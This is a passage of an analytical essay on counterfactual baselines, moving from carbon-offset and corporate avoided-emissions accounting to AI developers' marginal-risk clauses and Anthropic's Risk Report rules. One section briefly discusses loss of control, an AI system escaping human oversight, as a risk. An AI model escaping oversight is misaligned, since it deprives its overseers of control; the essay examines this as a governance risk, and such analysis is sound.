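Economists call this adverse selection. The usual example is health insurance sold at one price to everyone, which most attracts people who expect to be ill. No one in the forest example has to lie or change how they manage their land, so an auditor would find nothing wrong with any of the applications.

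The regulator could set the baseline above the average, for example at 130 tonnes. Only the densest forest would then earn credits, and only 10 per hectare. But an owner who was about to log the 100-tonne forest would get no credits for sparing it. The regulator could instead use smaller categories. If the forests differ because they contain different kinds of tree, it could compare each one with others of the same kind. This helps as long as the data are good enough and owners don't know of other differences that the categories miss.

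### California's forests

The best measurement of this problem comes from California, which lets companies under its emissions cap use forest credits to cover some of their emissions. The state sets an average carbon stock, called "common practice", for certain forest types in each region. Near the start of a project, the owner of a forest with more carbon than this average can earn credits for the difference, in exchange for agreeing to keep the carbon there long term.

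*Systematic over‐crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* (Badgley, Freeman, Hamman et al., 2022) compared the records of these projects with detailed forest inventory data and argued that the regional averages combine ecologically different forests. Suppose half of a region is wet forest with 200 tonnes per hectare and the other half is dry forest with 100. The average is 150, so an owner of ordinary wet forest can claim 50 credits per hectare. A developer seeking profitable projects will therefore look in the wet half.

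"Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program" recalculated the baselines by comparing projects with more similar forests, and estimated that the state had issued about 30 million credits too many (90% confidence interval 20.5 million to 38.6 million). Chance is very unlikely to explain all of that excess. The errors should have roughly cancelled out if projects had been spread evenly across each region's forests, but they mostly favoured the developers.

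The California Air Resources Board (2021), which runs the programme, disputed this, maintaining that its rules ensure that credits are real, permanent and additional to a "conservative business-as-usual scenario". ProPublica's *The California Air Resources Board Challenges Our Carbon Credits Investigations. We Respond* reports that the board also objected to the researchers using their own definition of additionality. Under the state's definition, any carbon above the baseline it has set is additional.

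The regulator is right that these projects followed its rules, and the study didn't depend on showing otherwise. But the regulator's reply treats everything above the official baseline as additional by definition, so no evidence could ever show that the baseline is too low. Meeting a legal definition also doesn't offset the tonne that the credit's buyer emits.

The Pacific Forest Trust, a conservation group that takes part in the offset market, makes a better argument in *"Massive Over-Crediting" of California's forest offsets* (2021), which describes the average as a safeguard. An owner could otherwise claim to have been about to cut down nearly everything, and earn credits for not doing so. The average prevents this by denying credits for avoiding losses below the level of the neighbouring forests. The Trust also warns against assuming that a forest full of old trees will stay that way,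 and cites the Pacific Lumber Company, which became notorious for logging its old redwoods.

Both points are correct, but they don't refute the study. A floor based on similar forests would also stop owners from making extreme claims, without rewarding them for owning the right kind of tree. The point about logging shows that some owners deserve their credits, but others would have kept their trees anyway, and a better average wouldn't detect them either. The figure of 30 million is therefore an estimate of only those unsound credits that came from badly drawn averages.

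Later research has tried to improve the averages. *New Research Shows Opportunity to Improve California Forest Carbon Market*, published by EDF, an environmental group that supports carbon markets, describes a method that accounts for geography and the mix of tree species. California was also amending its offset rules in 2026, according to CFCC, a trade group.

A 2025 California law limits the damage from bad baselines by counting offsets within the state's total allowance budget. Suppose the cap is 100 tonnes and companies use 5 offset credits. Previously, they could emit 105 tonnes, so 5 worthless credits meant 5 extra tonnes. If the state withdraws one allowance for each credit used, companies can still emit only 100. A bad baseline then still wastes money and rewards the wrong forest owners, but it no longer raises emissions above the cap.

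### The Paris Agreement's rules

Article 6.4 of the 2015 Paris Agreement created a successor to the CDM. The agreement also changed the position of countries that sell credits, because every country now has a climate pledge. If a country sells 100 tonnes of reductions that the buyer counts towards its pledge, the seller has to add 100 tonnes of emissions back to its own accounts. If the reductions weren't real, the seller has to find another 100 tonnes of reductions elsewhere.

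Cames and colleagues, writing before governments had agreed the detailed rules, expected this to make countries with ambitious pledges more careful about what they sold. They also suggested that baselines might have to be based on those pledges rather than on a forecast of business as usual. The incentive is weak if a pledge is easy to meet, as Russia's Kyoto target was.

The rules that governments adopted in Glasgow in 2021 for the Paris Agreement's crediting mechanism require baselines to be below business as usual. A crediting method can base them on the best available technology that is economically feasible, on a benchmark at least as strict as the average of the best-performing comparable activities, or on actual or past emissions, adjusted downward. In May 2025 the mechanism's Supervisory Body, which has a role similar to that of the CDM's Executive Board, adopted a standard for setting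 baselines under these rules and lowering them over time.

Lowering a baseline takes a larger share of credits from projects that reduce emissions by less. Suppose, for illustration, that business-as-usual emissions are 100 tonnes a year, and the baseline starts at 90 and falls by 0.9 tonnes each year. A wind farm that emits nothing earns 90 credits in the first year and about 82 in the tenth, a fall of 9%. A factory that has become more efficient but still emits 70 tonnes a year earns 20 credits in the first year and about 12 in the tenth, a fall of about 40%.

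This means that the adjustment is hardest on partial improvements and does little about wind farms that needed no help.

A baseline set below business as usual can compensate for projects that would have gone ahead without credits, as the 2010 UNFCCC paper explained. Suppose 100 projects each reduce emissions by 100 tonnes below business as usual, but 20 of them would have happened anyway. With a business-as-usual baseline, the projects earn 10,000 credits for 8,000 tonnes of real reductions. If a stricter baseline gives each project only 80 credits, the total is 8,000, which matches the real reductions.

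But the lower income can stop only the projects that needed it. If 20 of the 80 genuine projects drop out, the remaining 80 projects earn 6,400 credits for 6,000 real tonnes, and the scheme is over-crediting again. The cut also has to be about as large as the share of projects that would have gone ahead anyway. If that share is half, as seems to have been true of the CDM's wind farms in India, a 20% cut still leaves 8,000 credits for 5,000 real tonnes.

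There is still a good case for lowering baselines over time, because technology improves and a fixed baseline gets more generous every year. But investors need to know roughly what a project will earn before they pay for it. As a compromise, Schneider and colleagues proposed in 2012 that regulators publish the baseline's path in advance. The regulator then bears the risk of guessing wrong, since even a falling baseline can be too high if solar power gets cheaper much faster than expected.

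CDM projects that moved to the new mechanism faced easier requirements at first. Under the Glasgow rules, developers had until the end of 2023 to apply to transfer a project, and the host country had to approve the transfer. A transferred project could keep using its CDM method until the end of 2025 or the end of its crediting period, whichever came first. During that time, it could earn Paris Agreement credits against a Kyoto Protocol baseline.

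Governments also allowed countries to count some old CDM credits towards their first Paris pledges if the project had registered in 2013 or later. This excluded most CDM projects, because developers had rushed to register before the end of 2012. But a project's registration date has little to do with the quality of its credits. The rule could admit a wind farm registered in 2013 that had never needed the credits and exclude a landfill project from 2011 that would have stopped burning its methane without them.

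## Companies' avoided-emissions claims and the proposal for separate statements, 2013 to 2026

Many companies claim avoided emissions without applying for carbon credits. They publish the figure in an annual report or an advertisement, so no board or regulator has to approve the baseline. Unlike a bad carbon credit, a false claim doesn't directly allow anyone else to emit more, but it can mislead customers and investors about which companies are helping the climate.

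Some people call these figures "scope 4" emissions. BusinessGreen's *How 'Scope 4' emissions can help and hinder sustainability efforts* describes the term as an emerging accounting concept and warns companies about greenwashing. The GHG Protocol has only three scopes, and the label is unfortunate because it suggests that avoided emissions belong in the same account as real ones.

### Claims about products

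The chemical industry's international association and the WBCSD started work on common guidelines for such claims in 2012, according to the association's own account (ICCA, 2017). The basic method is to compare the full life-cycle emissions of two products that give the user the same benefit.

The chemical industry published a guide in 2013, and its European association, Cefic, later claimed that chemical products could avoid 2.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, objected that this kind of accounting requires no change in how the industry makes chemicals. It also asked why the transport sector should change if the chemical industry claims all the credit for transport's reductions.

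The first objection is more serious because a manufacturer, like the refrigerator factory, could claim more avoided emissions every year just by selling more. The second is weaker because a haulage company that burns less fuel reports lower scope 1 emissions no matter who else takes credit.

Investors still have a reason to want the figure. Mirova, an asset manager, points out that a company making batteries for electric cars can have a larger carbon footprint than a fast-fashion company with similar revenue, although only the battery maker is necessary for the shift away from fossil fuels. Trellis, a news site about sustainable business, reports that Mirova uses avoided emissions to compare the companies it invests in. Mirova's example is a good argument for looking beyond the footprint, but a weaker one for a figure in tonnes, because an investor could also learn what the company does from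 the share of its revenue that comes from batteries.

In 2017, 36% of the companies that answered a survey by CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data, said they sold products that help customers avoid emissions. Russell and Akopian describe a WRI review of claims by more than 300 companies. The companies' methods varied considerably, and outsiders often could not verify the results.

Broekhoff (2026), in *Can products avoid emissions?*, a report for the Stockholm Environment Institute, also found problems in the claims of six large producers of chemicals and industrial gases: Air Liquide, Air Products, BASF, Dow, DuPont and Linde. None of them fully followed good practice, though a company could fail that test on a single point. More seriously, most of the claims were "purely notional", meaning that they did not correspond to anything the company had deliberately done to cut emissions.

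Broekhoff supports counterfactual estimates in some cases. Earlier in 2026, Broekhoff and Gillenwater argued that companies should report the effects of their climate projects. A project involves a decision, such as paying for a supplier's new furnace, so one can ask what would have happened without it. But if a company has sold the same gas to the same customers for decades, it is hard to identify the action whose effect is being estimated.

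The chemical industry has had its own guidelines for more than a decade, so the result suggests that voluntary guidance has not been enough, although six companies can't represent every industry.

### Leaving out the products that do worse

Even if every baseline is fair, a company can mislead by choosing which products to count. Suppose two manufacturers share the market for washing machines. Each sells 1,000 efficient machines, which cause 1.5 tonnes of emissions apiece over their lives, and 1,000 inefficient ones, which cause 2.5 tonnes apiece. The average machine causes 2 tonnes, and both companies use that as their baseline.

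Each company reports that its efficient machines avoid 500 tonnes but leaves out its other machines, which cause 500 tonnes more than the baseline. Together they claim 1,000 tonnes, but the total would be zero if they counted all their machines. Whenever the baseline is the average of everything sold, the differences above and below it cancel out, so the total can be positive only if something is left out.

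The California forest programme had a similar problem, because owners whose forests held less carbon than average stayed out. With products, a single company can do the selecting itself, and an auditor who checks only the published figure would find the arithmetic correct.

Some definitions of avoided emissions allow the omission. The WBCSD's guidance, as GHG Protocol quotes it in the March 2026 white paper, defines avoided emissions as the difference between a scenario with the product and a reference scenario without it, in cases where the reference scenario has higher emissions. Under this definition, the inefficient washing machines have no avoided emissions rather than negative ones, so a company can leave them out without contradicting the definition.

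WRI's *Estimating and Reporting the Comparative Emissions Impacts of Products* avoids this problem by using a neutral term, "comparative" impact, for both positive and negative results. Similarly, the white paper's draft category for sold products covers any change in global emissions, and under its principles, companies should not report only their positive effects.

This principle would be hard to enforce, however, because a company with thousands of products would have to estimate the impact of each one, including those it would rather not advertise, or an auditor would have to check that the published ones were a fair sample. EFRAG (2026), which advises the European Union on corporate reporting, asked in a survey whether companies might use the proposed impact statement to report only positive effects and so obscure the harm from their other actions.

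### Two figures for electricity

Companies have more than ten years of practice at reporting two figures side by side. Under the GHG Protocol's 2015 guidance on scope 2, a company that operates in a market with electricity certificates or similar contracts must calculate its emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. The location-based figure uses the average emissions of the local grid. The market-based figure uses the contracts the company has signed and the certificates it has bought, regardless of which power plants supply its power.

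Suppose a grid delivers 100 megawatt-hours, 20 from wind and 80 from coal plants that emit 1 tonne per megawatt-hour. Two companies use 50 megawatt-hours each. Each reports 40 tonnes under the location-based method.

Now the first company buys certificates for all the wind power. Under the market-based method, it counts 20 of its 50 megawatt-hours as clean and the other 30 as coal, so it reports 30 tonnes. The second company should then count all its electricity as coal and report 50 tonnes. The total is still 80 tonnes, and every power plant has run as before. If the second company uses the grid average instead, it reports 40 tonnes, and the two reports together leave out 10 tonnes of emissions.

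A residual factor is the emission rate of the electricity left after other companies have claimed the clean power. The GHG Protocol still has to answer several questions for its new standard, including whether everyone could be required to use such factors.

Buying a certificate can have a real effect if the money helps build a wind farm. But a long-term contract that secures a bank loan for a new project does far more to get one built than a certificate bought from an old project, and the market-based method counts both the same way.

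Dual reporting is a useful test of whether the less favourable figure, here the location-based one, still gets attention when companies have to publish both. Anyone who opens a company's report should find it. But according to the white paper, programmes for setting corporate climate targets have historically focused on the physical inventory plus the market-based figure for scope 2. A company could therefore make progress towards its target by buying certificates while its location-based emissions stayed the same.

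This describes what the programmes have relied on, not how many companies met their targets mainly through certificates. Still, it shows that a disclosure rule doesn't determine which figure people use. Companies still reported the location-based figure, but the market-based one could determine whether a company counted as on track.

GHG Protocol is now revising the 2015 rules. A consultation on them drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries, mainly from companies (GHG Protocol, 2026). Respondents disagreed about what scope 2 figures are for and how buying electricity helps the climate, and the organisation is considering whether to offer several reporting methods to reflect these views. Requiring companies to use all of the methods would give readers more information, but letting each company pick one would be worse than dual reporting, because companies could leave out the less flattering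 figure.

### The four statements

The March 2026 white paper proposes extending the separation beyond electricity to everything else. GHG Protocol explains in its announcement that companies now buy low-carbon steel, aviation fuel certificates and carbon credits, and that much of the effect of these purchases does not appear in their reports. The original rules allowed companies to report them separately but gave little structure for doing so.

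A company's report could contain up to four statements. Suppose a machinery maker buys 1,000 tonnes of steel a year from a shared supply that causes 2 tonnes of emissions per tonne of steel. It also buys certificates for 400 tonnes of cleaner steel, at 0.5 tonnes each, and pays for an improvement at a steelworks in a region where it has no suppliers. With these invented figures, its entries for steel might look like this:

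| Statement | How it works | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inventory | Follows the physical flow of goods | 2,000 tonnes emitted |
| Market-based inventory | Follows contracts and certificates | 1,400 tonnes emitted |
| GHG impact statement | Compares the world with a baseline in which the company did not act | 300 tonnes avoided |
| Non-GHG indicators | Uses units other than tonnes of carbon dioxide | 40% of steel covered by low-carbon certificates |

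The company would not subtract the 300 tonnes from either of the totals above it, so it could not get a result like the refrigerator factory's negative emissions.

The impact statement would have up to five parts, covering effects inside the company, in its value chain, in its wider sector and in the rest of the world, and effects from the products it sells. The steelworks project would go under the wider sector, but the same project at one of the company's own suppliers would go under the value chain.

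Only the physical inventory is certain to be compulsory. The working group has not decided whether companies must publish the other statements, or whether the same tonne may appear in more than one of them. It also has not chosen the baselines for the impact statement or the safeguards against picking a favourable one. The white paper says that a company in doubt should underestimate its baseline emissions, which would make its claim smaller, but this leaves a lot of room for judgement.

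Additionality also has no agreed definition. The white paper lists eight from different organisations. Under several, a project is additional only if it would not have happened without income from carbon credits, which makes little sense for a company that pays for a supplier's furnace and never sells a credit. Others are broader and require that the outcome would not have occurred without the company's intervention. The broader definitions fit the impact statement better but are harder to test, because they have to cover everything from a cash grant to an ordinary sale.

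The proposal would keep the categories apart only in the GHG Protocol's own reports. The GHG Protocol regards combining them elsewhere as a policy decision. A target programme could, for example, subtract one of the machinery maker's figures from another. The white paper argues that if the GHG Protocol merged the figures itself, it would take this decision away from regulators and programmes.

That is reasonable for an organisation that writes accounting rules and has no power over governments. But it means all four statements could be honest and complete while the number that matters most to the company is still netted.

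### Would anybody act on the second figure?

One objection to separate statements is that companies ignore whatever falls outside the main total. Henry Richardson raised it on behalf of WattTime, a non-profit that estimates the emissions caused by electricity use, in a proposal submitted to an earlier GHG Protocol survey that closed in February 2023. Richardson argued that the GHG Protocol already had a sound method for estimating how an electricity project changes emissions, but that many companies ignored the results when making decisions because they didn't appear in inventories.

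Richardson therefore proposed putting the effects into scope 2 itself. A company would first calculate the emissions that its electricity use causes:

induced emissions = electricity used × marginal emission rate,

where the marginal rate is that of the power plants that run more when demand rises. It would then calculate the emissions avoided by renewable power that it had helped to bring about:

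avoided emissions = electricity generated × marginal emission rate where the generator is.

Both would be calculated for each place and, ideally, each hour. Because both use marginal rates, Richardson considers them comparable, unlike avoided emissions and an ordinary footprint.

Suppose a company uses 10,000 megawatt-hours a year on a grid with a marginal rate of 0.4 tonnes, so its induced emissions are 4,000 tonnes. It signs a contract for the same amount of wind power elsewhere in the country. Under the existing market-based method it can report zero wherever the wind farm is, but the proposed method would distinguish between these cases:

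| Wind farm | Avoided emissions (tonnes) | Induced minus avoided (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| New, on a coal-heavy grid at 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour | 9,000 | −5,000 |
| New, on a cleaner grid at 0.2 tonnes | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| On the coal-heavy grid, but would have been built anyway | 0 | 4,000 |

The top two rows show the new method's appeal. Unlike the existing method, it rewards a company for building where wind power replaces the most coal. The bottom row shows the new method's weakness, because the difference between −5,000 and 4,000 depends entirely on whether the wind farm would have existed without the contract. The CDM spent years failing to answer that question reliably. Richardson accepted that the method would need a rigorous additionality test but had not settled on one.

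In 2025 a group of electricity experts convened by the GHG Protocol drafted a plan with much the same structure, the Marginal Impact Method, which included a single "net impact" figure. The organisation's Independent Standards Board decided not to put it forward. The public consultation that followed covered avoided emissions from buying electricity, but not induced emissions or the netting of the two. The board sent the wider question to the working group that was preparing the four statements.

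So the impact of a company's electricity contracts may get its own statement, but for now it will not change the scope 2 total. Some large buyers of clean power seem content with this. The Emissions First Partnership, a coalition of 32 organisations that have bought more than 50 gigawatts of clean energy since 2008, welcomed both impact accounting and separate statements in a letter that GHG Protocol (2026) published.

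Richardson is probably right that managers pay most attention to the headline figure, and the record of scope 2 targets supports this. But that also makes merging avoided emissions into that figure risky, because a company has the strongest reason to inflate its baseline when doing so lowers the number everyone judges it by. A regulator that wants companies to care about their wider impact could instead set a separate target for it, which the white paper would allow.

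### What ECOS and IETA want

The white paper drew almost 500 responses, according to GHG Protocol. Two of the more detailed ones came from ECOS (2026), a coalition of environmental groups that works on technical standards, and IETA (2026), the emissions trading association that had defended the CDM. Both support separate statements in general but want quite different things from them.

| Issue | ECOS | IETA |
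|---|---|---|
| Priority | Make the physical inventory and the non-GHG indicators compulsory | Finish the rules for the market-based inventory first |
| Impact statement | Optional, with its limits stated openly | Optional, with simple and flexible rules |
| Baselines and additionality | Very strict rules, if possible for each sector | No additionality requirement |
| Combining figures | Prohibit it, including in programmes that build on the standard | Would accept the market-based inventory as an adjustment to the physical one |

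ECOS considers the impact statement the most likely of the four to lead to greenwashing. Companies would have strong incentives to choose a baseline that exaggerates the change they made, and ECOS sees no way to close every loophole. It cites research and press investigations that found the benefits of voluntary carbon credits had been greatly overstated. It prefers indicators such as the share of investment going into low-carbon technology, which give investors much of the same information without requiring a counterfactual.

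ECOS also worries about market-based figures. A steelmaker might replace a little of the coal in a blast furnace with hydrogen or biomass and sell "green steel" certificates on that basis. The buyer's market-based emissions would fall, while the income from the certificates would help keep a polluting furnace open for decades.

ECOS wants companies to be free to complete only parts of the impact statement, partly to spare them work, but this could make selective reporting easier. The manufacturer in the earlier example could then report only its efficient washing machines. A better compromise might be to let a company skip a whole category, such as sold products, but require it to include everything significant in any category it does report.

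IETA wants carbon credits to count in the market-based inventory, arguing that a company that buys a credit owns the environmental benefit. A company that emits 10,000 tonnes and buys 4,000 credits could then report 10,000 tonnes in one statement and 6,000 in another. Readers would see both figures, and IETA is right that clear ownership helps prevent two companies from claiming the same tonne. But the 6,000-tonne figure would be only as reliable as the baseline behind the credits, even though it would appear in a statement that is supposed to contain no counterfactuals.

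IETA also argues that an additionality test doesn't fit an inventory, which only assigns emissions to somebody. That is true of an ordinary purchase of steel or electricity. IETA opposes the test for the impact statement too, arguing that companies that acted early would get no recognition. This objection is less convincing, because without the test the statement would no longer measure what the company changed. Companies that acted early could show their good performance in the physical inventory or in the indicators.

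IETA fears that reporting negative effects would require companies to trace the consequences of their actions ever further into the economy, and that some consequences would become known only years later. This is a fair practical concern, but it also applies to positive effects, since the savings from a new refrigerator are a forecast too. A company that can estimate its positive effects should usually be able to estimate its negative ones. The white paper's suggestion that companies report leakage when it is significant would limit the work.

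ECOS and IETA disagree about most of the details, but both want the impact statement to be optional. Companies with flattering results would probably publish it and the others would not. This would extend across companies the selective reporting that already occurs among a single company's products.

### The timetable after July 2026

On 29 July 2026, GHG Protocol (2026) announced that it would combine its corporate standards with one from the International Organization for Standardization. The new standard will replace separate documents on company inventories, scope 2 and scope 3, and will include the rules for the additional statements. A draft is due for public consultation in the second quarter of 2027, and the final version in the fourth quarter of 2028.

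Early feedback strongly supported separate statements, including one on the impact of companies' actions. Many respondents are probably companies that want recognition for such actions, so their support is better evidence of demand for that statement than of its reliability.

Companies that want to start before the detailed rules are published have only brief interim advice. Under that advice, they should report their physical emissions, their market-based emissions and the impacts of their actions separately, without subtracting one from another. Until the detailed rules are published, companies choose their own baselines.

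## How AI developers came to report marginal risk, 2023 to 2026

AI developers also choose their own baselines, usually in their safety frameworks. In a safety framework, a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test its models for and which safeguards it will add if a model has them. Developers gradually added comparisons with competitors' models to these frameworks.

### From open models to company policies

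Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first framework in September 2023. As Williams and colleagues recount, the framework allowed Anthropic to loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments.

The idea of marginal risk gained ground through a separate debate about whether developers should release models that anyone can download. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that the relevant question was how much risk such a model adds beyond existing technology, such as a search engine. They wanted analysts to first describe the risks and defences that exist without open models, then look for evidence of what the models change. They found that the research of the time was not good enough to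 determine the added risk for misuses such as cyberattacks and bioweapons.

Earlier work on marginal risk concerned a whole class of models, but companies soon applied similar reasoning to their own safeguards, with their competitors' models as the baseline. In October 2024 Anthropic widened its emergency exception to cover cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, because its contribution to the total risk would be small. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose first frameworks had no such provision, added their own versions in February and April 2025, respectively.

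By October 2025 thirteen organisations had published frameworks, and Williams and colleagues counted at least six that referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: those of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They counted a little generously. Amazon's framework compares the company's models with public research and existing tools such as internet search. Those tools might include rival models, but the framework doesn't mention them. Microsoft's framework does mention models that anyone can download.

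Meta's framework has the strictest wording. A model reaches its "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. Taken literally, this has an odd result. Suppose two companies' models could each help a terrorist make the same weapon, and nothing else could. The terrorist doesn't need either model in particular, so neither reaches the threshold, although the attack would be impossible if neither existed. Several companies can claim the same avoided tonnes, but here both developers can disclaim the same attack. (It is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice, so it may not reason this way.)

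Courts have faced the same problem. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who works at five asbestos mines over a career, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway from exposure at the other four. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every mine liable.

The frameworks also differ in how clearly they state their baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, the 2025 paper by Alaga and Chen, found developers inconsistent about whether their baseline includes modern AI systems. It recommends that they state which kind of baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk from all models by the time it becomes unacceptable. Stating the baseline would take a developer almost no effort and would let readers tell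 when two companies' figures are not comparable, though developers could still choose a lenient baseline.

### When OpenAI could lower its safeguards

OpenAI's clause of April 2025 came with more conditions than Anthropic's. It applied if a competitor released a model with dangerous capabilities, in one of the areas that OpenAI tracks, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then lower the safeguards it required of itself in that area, provided that it

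- had rigorously confirmed that this had happened,
- judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledged the change, and
- kept its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and shared information to back this up.

The last condition was meant to prevent a race to the bottom. It would stop OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it sets no minimum level of safeguards. If the competitor weakened its safeguards again, OpenAI could weaken its own and still be slightly more careful.

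To use a clause like this properly, a company has to make three judgements, each of which Williams and colleagues consider hard. The first is whether the competitor's model has the dangerous capability. Companies struggle to determine this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections without having determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A company assessing a competitor's model may have to rely on press releases and published test results, which can be incomplete or exaggerated. Collaborating on evaluations, as companies have sometimes done, would help.

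Next, the company must judge whether the competitor's safeguards are weaker. Some of those safeguards may be confidential, and others don't show in the model's behaviour. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection with different techniques. Companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well even their own safeguards work, so they have little basis for comparison.

Finally, the developer must show that lowering its safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. For deliberate misuse, this depends on how criminals choose between models. The argument works if they already know about the competitor's less protected model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both. But they may know only the more famous model, find a downloadable one too difficult to run, or be able to do more by combining two models with different strengths.

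The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, whatever other chatbots do. A second company that lowers its safeguards puts its own users at risk too.

The assumption that a competitor's dangerous model makes the risk from one's own redundant is weakest for loss of control, meaning an AI system that escapes human oversight. If one model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, and a second model independently has the same chance, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. A developer that measured the second model's marginal risk honestly would therefore find that it adds 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as if the first model did not exist. The problem in this case is more with the assumption of redundancy than with the concept of marginal risk.

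A company's mistakes in these judgements are also unlikely to cancel out, because a company that overestimates a competitor's model or underestimates the competitor's safeguards is allowed to spend less on its own safeguards. Wind developers in the CDM had a similar incentive, but they knew the facts about their own projects. An AI company lacks the equivalent facts about its competitor, so it could get the answer wrong even if it is scrupulous.

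### Risk creep

In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several of these companies, warned that using marginal risk could lead to "risk creep". It suggested that common industry practices might help, but did not say what those practices should be.

Williams and colleagues describe two ways safety standards could erode. The erosion could be sudden, if a single developer abandons its safeguards and the others lower theirs to stay competitive, so that the least responsible company in effect sets the baseline for everyone. It could also be gradual, if each company makes a change that adds only a little risk and nobody tracks the combined risk. This can happen even if every company assesses its own contribution perfectly, as with the five successive releases in the ransomware example.

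These arguments rest on the wording of the policies and on companies' incentives. Williams and colleagues give no example of a company that lowered its safeguards under such a clause. The evidence from the HFC-23 plants is much stronger, because their records show plants responding to the incentive. But a clause that lets a company do less when others do less is an obvious risk, and other industries seem to manage without one. As Williams and colleagues point out, it is hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor has had more fatal crashes.

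### The case for measuring marginal risk

Williams and colleagues think it is generally sensible to ask how much risk a model adds, and object only to using a competitor's model as the baseline. Marginal risk is easier to measure than total risk, and it isolates what a single developer can change, which may be very little if a dangerous capability is already freely available.

Anthropic makes a stronger version of this argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which it rewrote in February and last revised in July. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

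This is a serious argument about what a developer should do, but a much weaker one about what it should report, since a company can go ahead because of its competitors and still tell the public how dangerous its models are. The argument also treats competitors' conduct as fixed. If two companies each treat the other's risk as unavoidable, both can justify going ahead, even if either would have stopped if the other had.

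Anthropic's previous policy had included the exception for competitors with weaker safeguards since October 2024, so Anthropic is not quite right to say that the policy committed it to reducing its absolute risk to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. The new policy is still a real change, as Anthropic says, because it makes the exception part of its basic reasoning and adds reporting rules to go with it.

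### Anthropic's rules for Risk Reports

Anthropic has now committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, such as terrorists using its models to make biological weapons, the report must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. It must also give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic considers some models a significant risk in absolute terms, it promises to say so, even if their marginal contribution is small.

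Extra rules apply when marginal risk helps to justify a decision. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. The next table shows who must approve what.

| Basis for going ahead | What the Risk Report must contain | Who must approve it |
|---|---|---|
| The risks and benefits of Anthropic's own models | Absolute risk for each threat, an overall assessment, and a judgement on whether the benefits justify the risks | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
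| Partly a marginal risk analysis, when the industry-wide risk is high | All of the above, plus four further disclosures | The same two people |
| A marginal risk analysis that plays a major role | The same as in the row above | The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust as well |

(The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body that chooses some of the company's directors.)

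The four disclosures cover how Anthropic's models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, how that comparison affected the risk assessment, what benefits come from keeping or improving its models, and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The second is probably the most useful to an outsider, because it shows how much the conclusion depends on the comparison.

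Like the GHG Protocol, these rules require the absolute figure and allow the comparison only as a supplement. Anthropic goes further by making a decision harder to approve when it depends on the comparison, which is the less reliable figure. Carbon accounting has no close equivalent for a company's own reports.

But Anthropic decides for itself whether the extra rules apply. It must publish the four disclosures only if it judges the industry-wide risk to be "high", a word the policy doesn't define. If it judged that risk to be moderate, it could use a comparison with competitors to justify a release without publishing any of them. Whether a comparison matters "partly" or plays "a major role" is also a matter of opinion, and the executives who would otherwise approve the report have some reason to prefer the first description.

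The policy also commits Anthropic to be stricter in two situations that depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and will delay until it can. The policy does not firmly promise a delay when some competitors are careless and close behind, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases outside the two commitments.

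### Two baselines for dangerous capabilities

Elsewhere in the same policy, Anthropic uses different baselines to define the capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. One threshold concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. In a footnote, Anthropic gives an example of what "otherwise" could mean, which is a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

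This is a fixed-date baseline, which has the advantage of holding every new model to the same comparison. With a rolling baseline, a model that could replace a leading specialist would count as adding nothing if last year's model could already do so. However, the footnote gives 2023 only as an example, and it applies only to this threshold. Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis uses a rolling baseline, made up of whatever other AI systems exist at the time. A reader who sees only the footnote could easily misunderstand how the company makes its comparisons.

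The other threshold concerns AI that automates research, including research on AI itself. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation, so that one year brings as much progress as two would at the baseline rate. In Anthropic's example, if the resources behind AI models effectively grow ninefold in a normal year, they would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at the doubled rate.

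The baseline has two parts, and progress must be twice as fast as both to cross the threshold. One is the fastest rate that Anthropic has observed without significant help from AI, sustained over at least three generations of models. The other is a counterfactual, the rate Anthropic would expect without that help. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that doubling the counterfactual rate alone is not enough. If progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold, AI has doubled the counterfactual rate, since two years of threefold progress multiply to ninefold. Anthropic would still not consider the threshold crossed, because progress is no faster than before.

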